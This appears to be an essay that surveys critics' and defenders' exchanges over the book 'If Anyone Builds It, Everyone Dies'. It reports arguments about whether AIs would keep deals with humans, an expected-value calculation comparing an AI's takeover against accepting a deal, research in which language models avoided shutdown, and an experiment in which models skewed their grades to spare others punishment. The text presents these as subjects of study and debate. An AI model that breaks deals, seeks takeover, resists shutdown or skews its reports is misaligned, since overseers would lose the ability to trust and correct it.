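The page that changed McCluskey's mind is about whether AIs would keep their promises. MIRI argues that natural selection is unlikely to produce people who keep deals only when their long-term reputation is at stake. A general distaste for lying and cheating could evolve more easily, so we sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit us. A mind with a different origin would have no particular reason to share this habit.

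McCluskey writes on Bayesian Investor that this convinced him he had been "thoughtlessly overconfident" about making deals with AIs, and he is now mildly pessimistic. But he finds the details of MIRI's reasoning weird. He thinks human honour is mostly cultural, and an AI trained on human writing is more likely to pick up a culture than a set of genes. He also thinks AIs would have good reason to be honest if many of them had to trade with each other. He has trouble respecting anyone who is more than 80% sure that AIs will break their promises.

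The philosopher Will MacAskill had used the idea of deals in his review on Twitter. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes MacAskill to mean that AIs that dislike risk would settle for a salary instead of trying to take over. For example, suppose an AI values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the last. A successful takeover would bring it 1,000,000 units, a deal 10,000, and a failed takeover nothing. The AI values the takeover at 1,000 and the deal at 100, so it prefers the deal if its chance of taking over is below 10%. An AI that didn't mind risk would prefer the deal only if that chance was below 1%.

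Bensinger argued in a long reply to MacAskill that dislike of risk makes an AI somewhat safer, but only while it is fairly weak. As the AI becomes more capable, a takeover becomes less risky, and leaving people in charge may come to look riskier because they could build a rival. An AI that could take over would also have no incentive to keep a deal it had made when it was weak. Bensinger referred readers to the page that had persuaded McCluskey for this argument.

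### When defenders pointed to the site

MacAskill doesn't discuss that page in his answer. He says Bensinger misread him as favouring a race to superintelligence. He thinks it would be extremely valuable to have the option to slow AI down, and he doesn't oppose government monitoring of AI chips. He admits that he worded one sentence on the subject poorly, and he has some sympathy with the complaint that his review didn't sound alarmed enough.

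MacAskill concedes nothing on the main question. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, depending on whom you ask, and says none of Bensinger's arguments shows that it is overwhelmingly likely. Bensinger had written that current safety work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident of that, especially if researchers will have help from AIs and some extra time. He adds that he probably won't reply again.

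Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had misread MacAskill's review, and Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident and added a correction to his reply. The two sides turned out to agree about much of the policy. But most of the pages Bensinger cited explain why superintelligence is dangerous, which MacAskill already accepted. It isn't clear whether MacAskill used the supplement for his review. The passages Bensinger quotes from the review don't cite the supplement, though one mentions an argument that Yudkowsky makes "elsewhere".

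The exchange under Transformer's *Book Review* was shorter. The review faulted the book for having no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. A commenter linked to MIRI's page about horses and added that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species. The comments show no reply from the reviewer on this point.

The link was only a partial answer. Horses survived because people found them useful and were fond of them, but most wild monkeys are alive because nobody has yet wanted their forest enough to clear it. The commenter's own fact about endangered species is the better reply, because it shows what happens to animals when people do want their land.

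Bentham's Bulldog got a much longer response from Max Harms of MIRI. The critic had quoted a passage from the supplement about an AI that learns to paint a barn red but might end up caring about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks instead of barns. He answered it with five differences between evolution and AI training. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms points out that the passage doesn't mention evolution, so the critic had changed the subject.

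One of the five differences is still relevant. Evolution couldn't plan ahead, but developers can, by training an AI in many situations. They can catch an AI that only likes bright colours by also asking for a grey barn, but this won't catch one that wants approving looks, because they will approve of every barn it paints correctly. Harms agrees that planning ahead gives some hope but doubts that developers will think of everything. His example is a person who becomes a computer program and then edits their own mind until all they want to do is accounting. Almost nothing in an AI's training would prepare it to treat such a being well.

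Harms also criticises the calculation behind his opponent's 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 90% chance that somebody builds dangerous AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that no warning stops it and an 80% chance that it can then defeat us:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

But each failure should make the next one more likely. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than optimists think, and several of the better methods he lists are versions of ordinary training. If the chance that the better methods fail is then 70% instead of 30%, the total rises to about 6%. If the chance that no warning stops the AI also rises to 70%, the total is nearly 11%, which is still far from certainty but four times the original figure.

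Harms and Bentham's Bulldog talked directly while Harms was writing, and this achieved more than the quotations had. Bentham's Bulldog had written that existing AIs are nice and friendly, but agreed after Harms objected that they hadn't been nice so much as unable to act independently. Harms admitted, after another reader pointed it out, that he had misunderstood what Bentham's Bulldog meant by training from human feedback. He also conceded that the book's main text doesn't fully explore how evolution differs from training. In a similar exchange with Harms under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier gave up one overstatement but kept her main objection.

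Mowshowitz, who strongly recommends the book, offers one reason why critics and defenders talk past each other. He thinks its arguments answer most of the objections he has seen, but admits that the answers aren't always easy to pick up from the printed text alone. The supplement was supposed to help with this, but a critic has to know that an answer exists before looking for it, and some of the answers don't fully answer the objection.

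New evidence has sometimes worked better. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* asks why an AI would want to survive. A commenter linked to research in which language models avoided being shut down, and the reviewer thanked them and wished the book had included more research like it.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. When the critic republished the review, he added a note about an Anthropic experiment. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for whoever produced the transcript. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When the researchers said that positive grades would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. The critic wrote that AIs might be starting to want things after all. Sparing someone punishment is very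 different from wanting to take over the world, but the result bears directly on the claim he had doubted.
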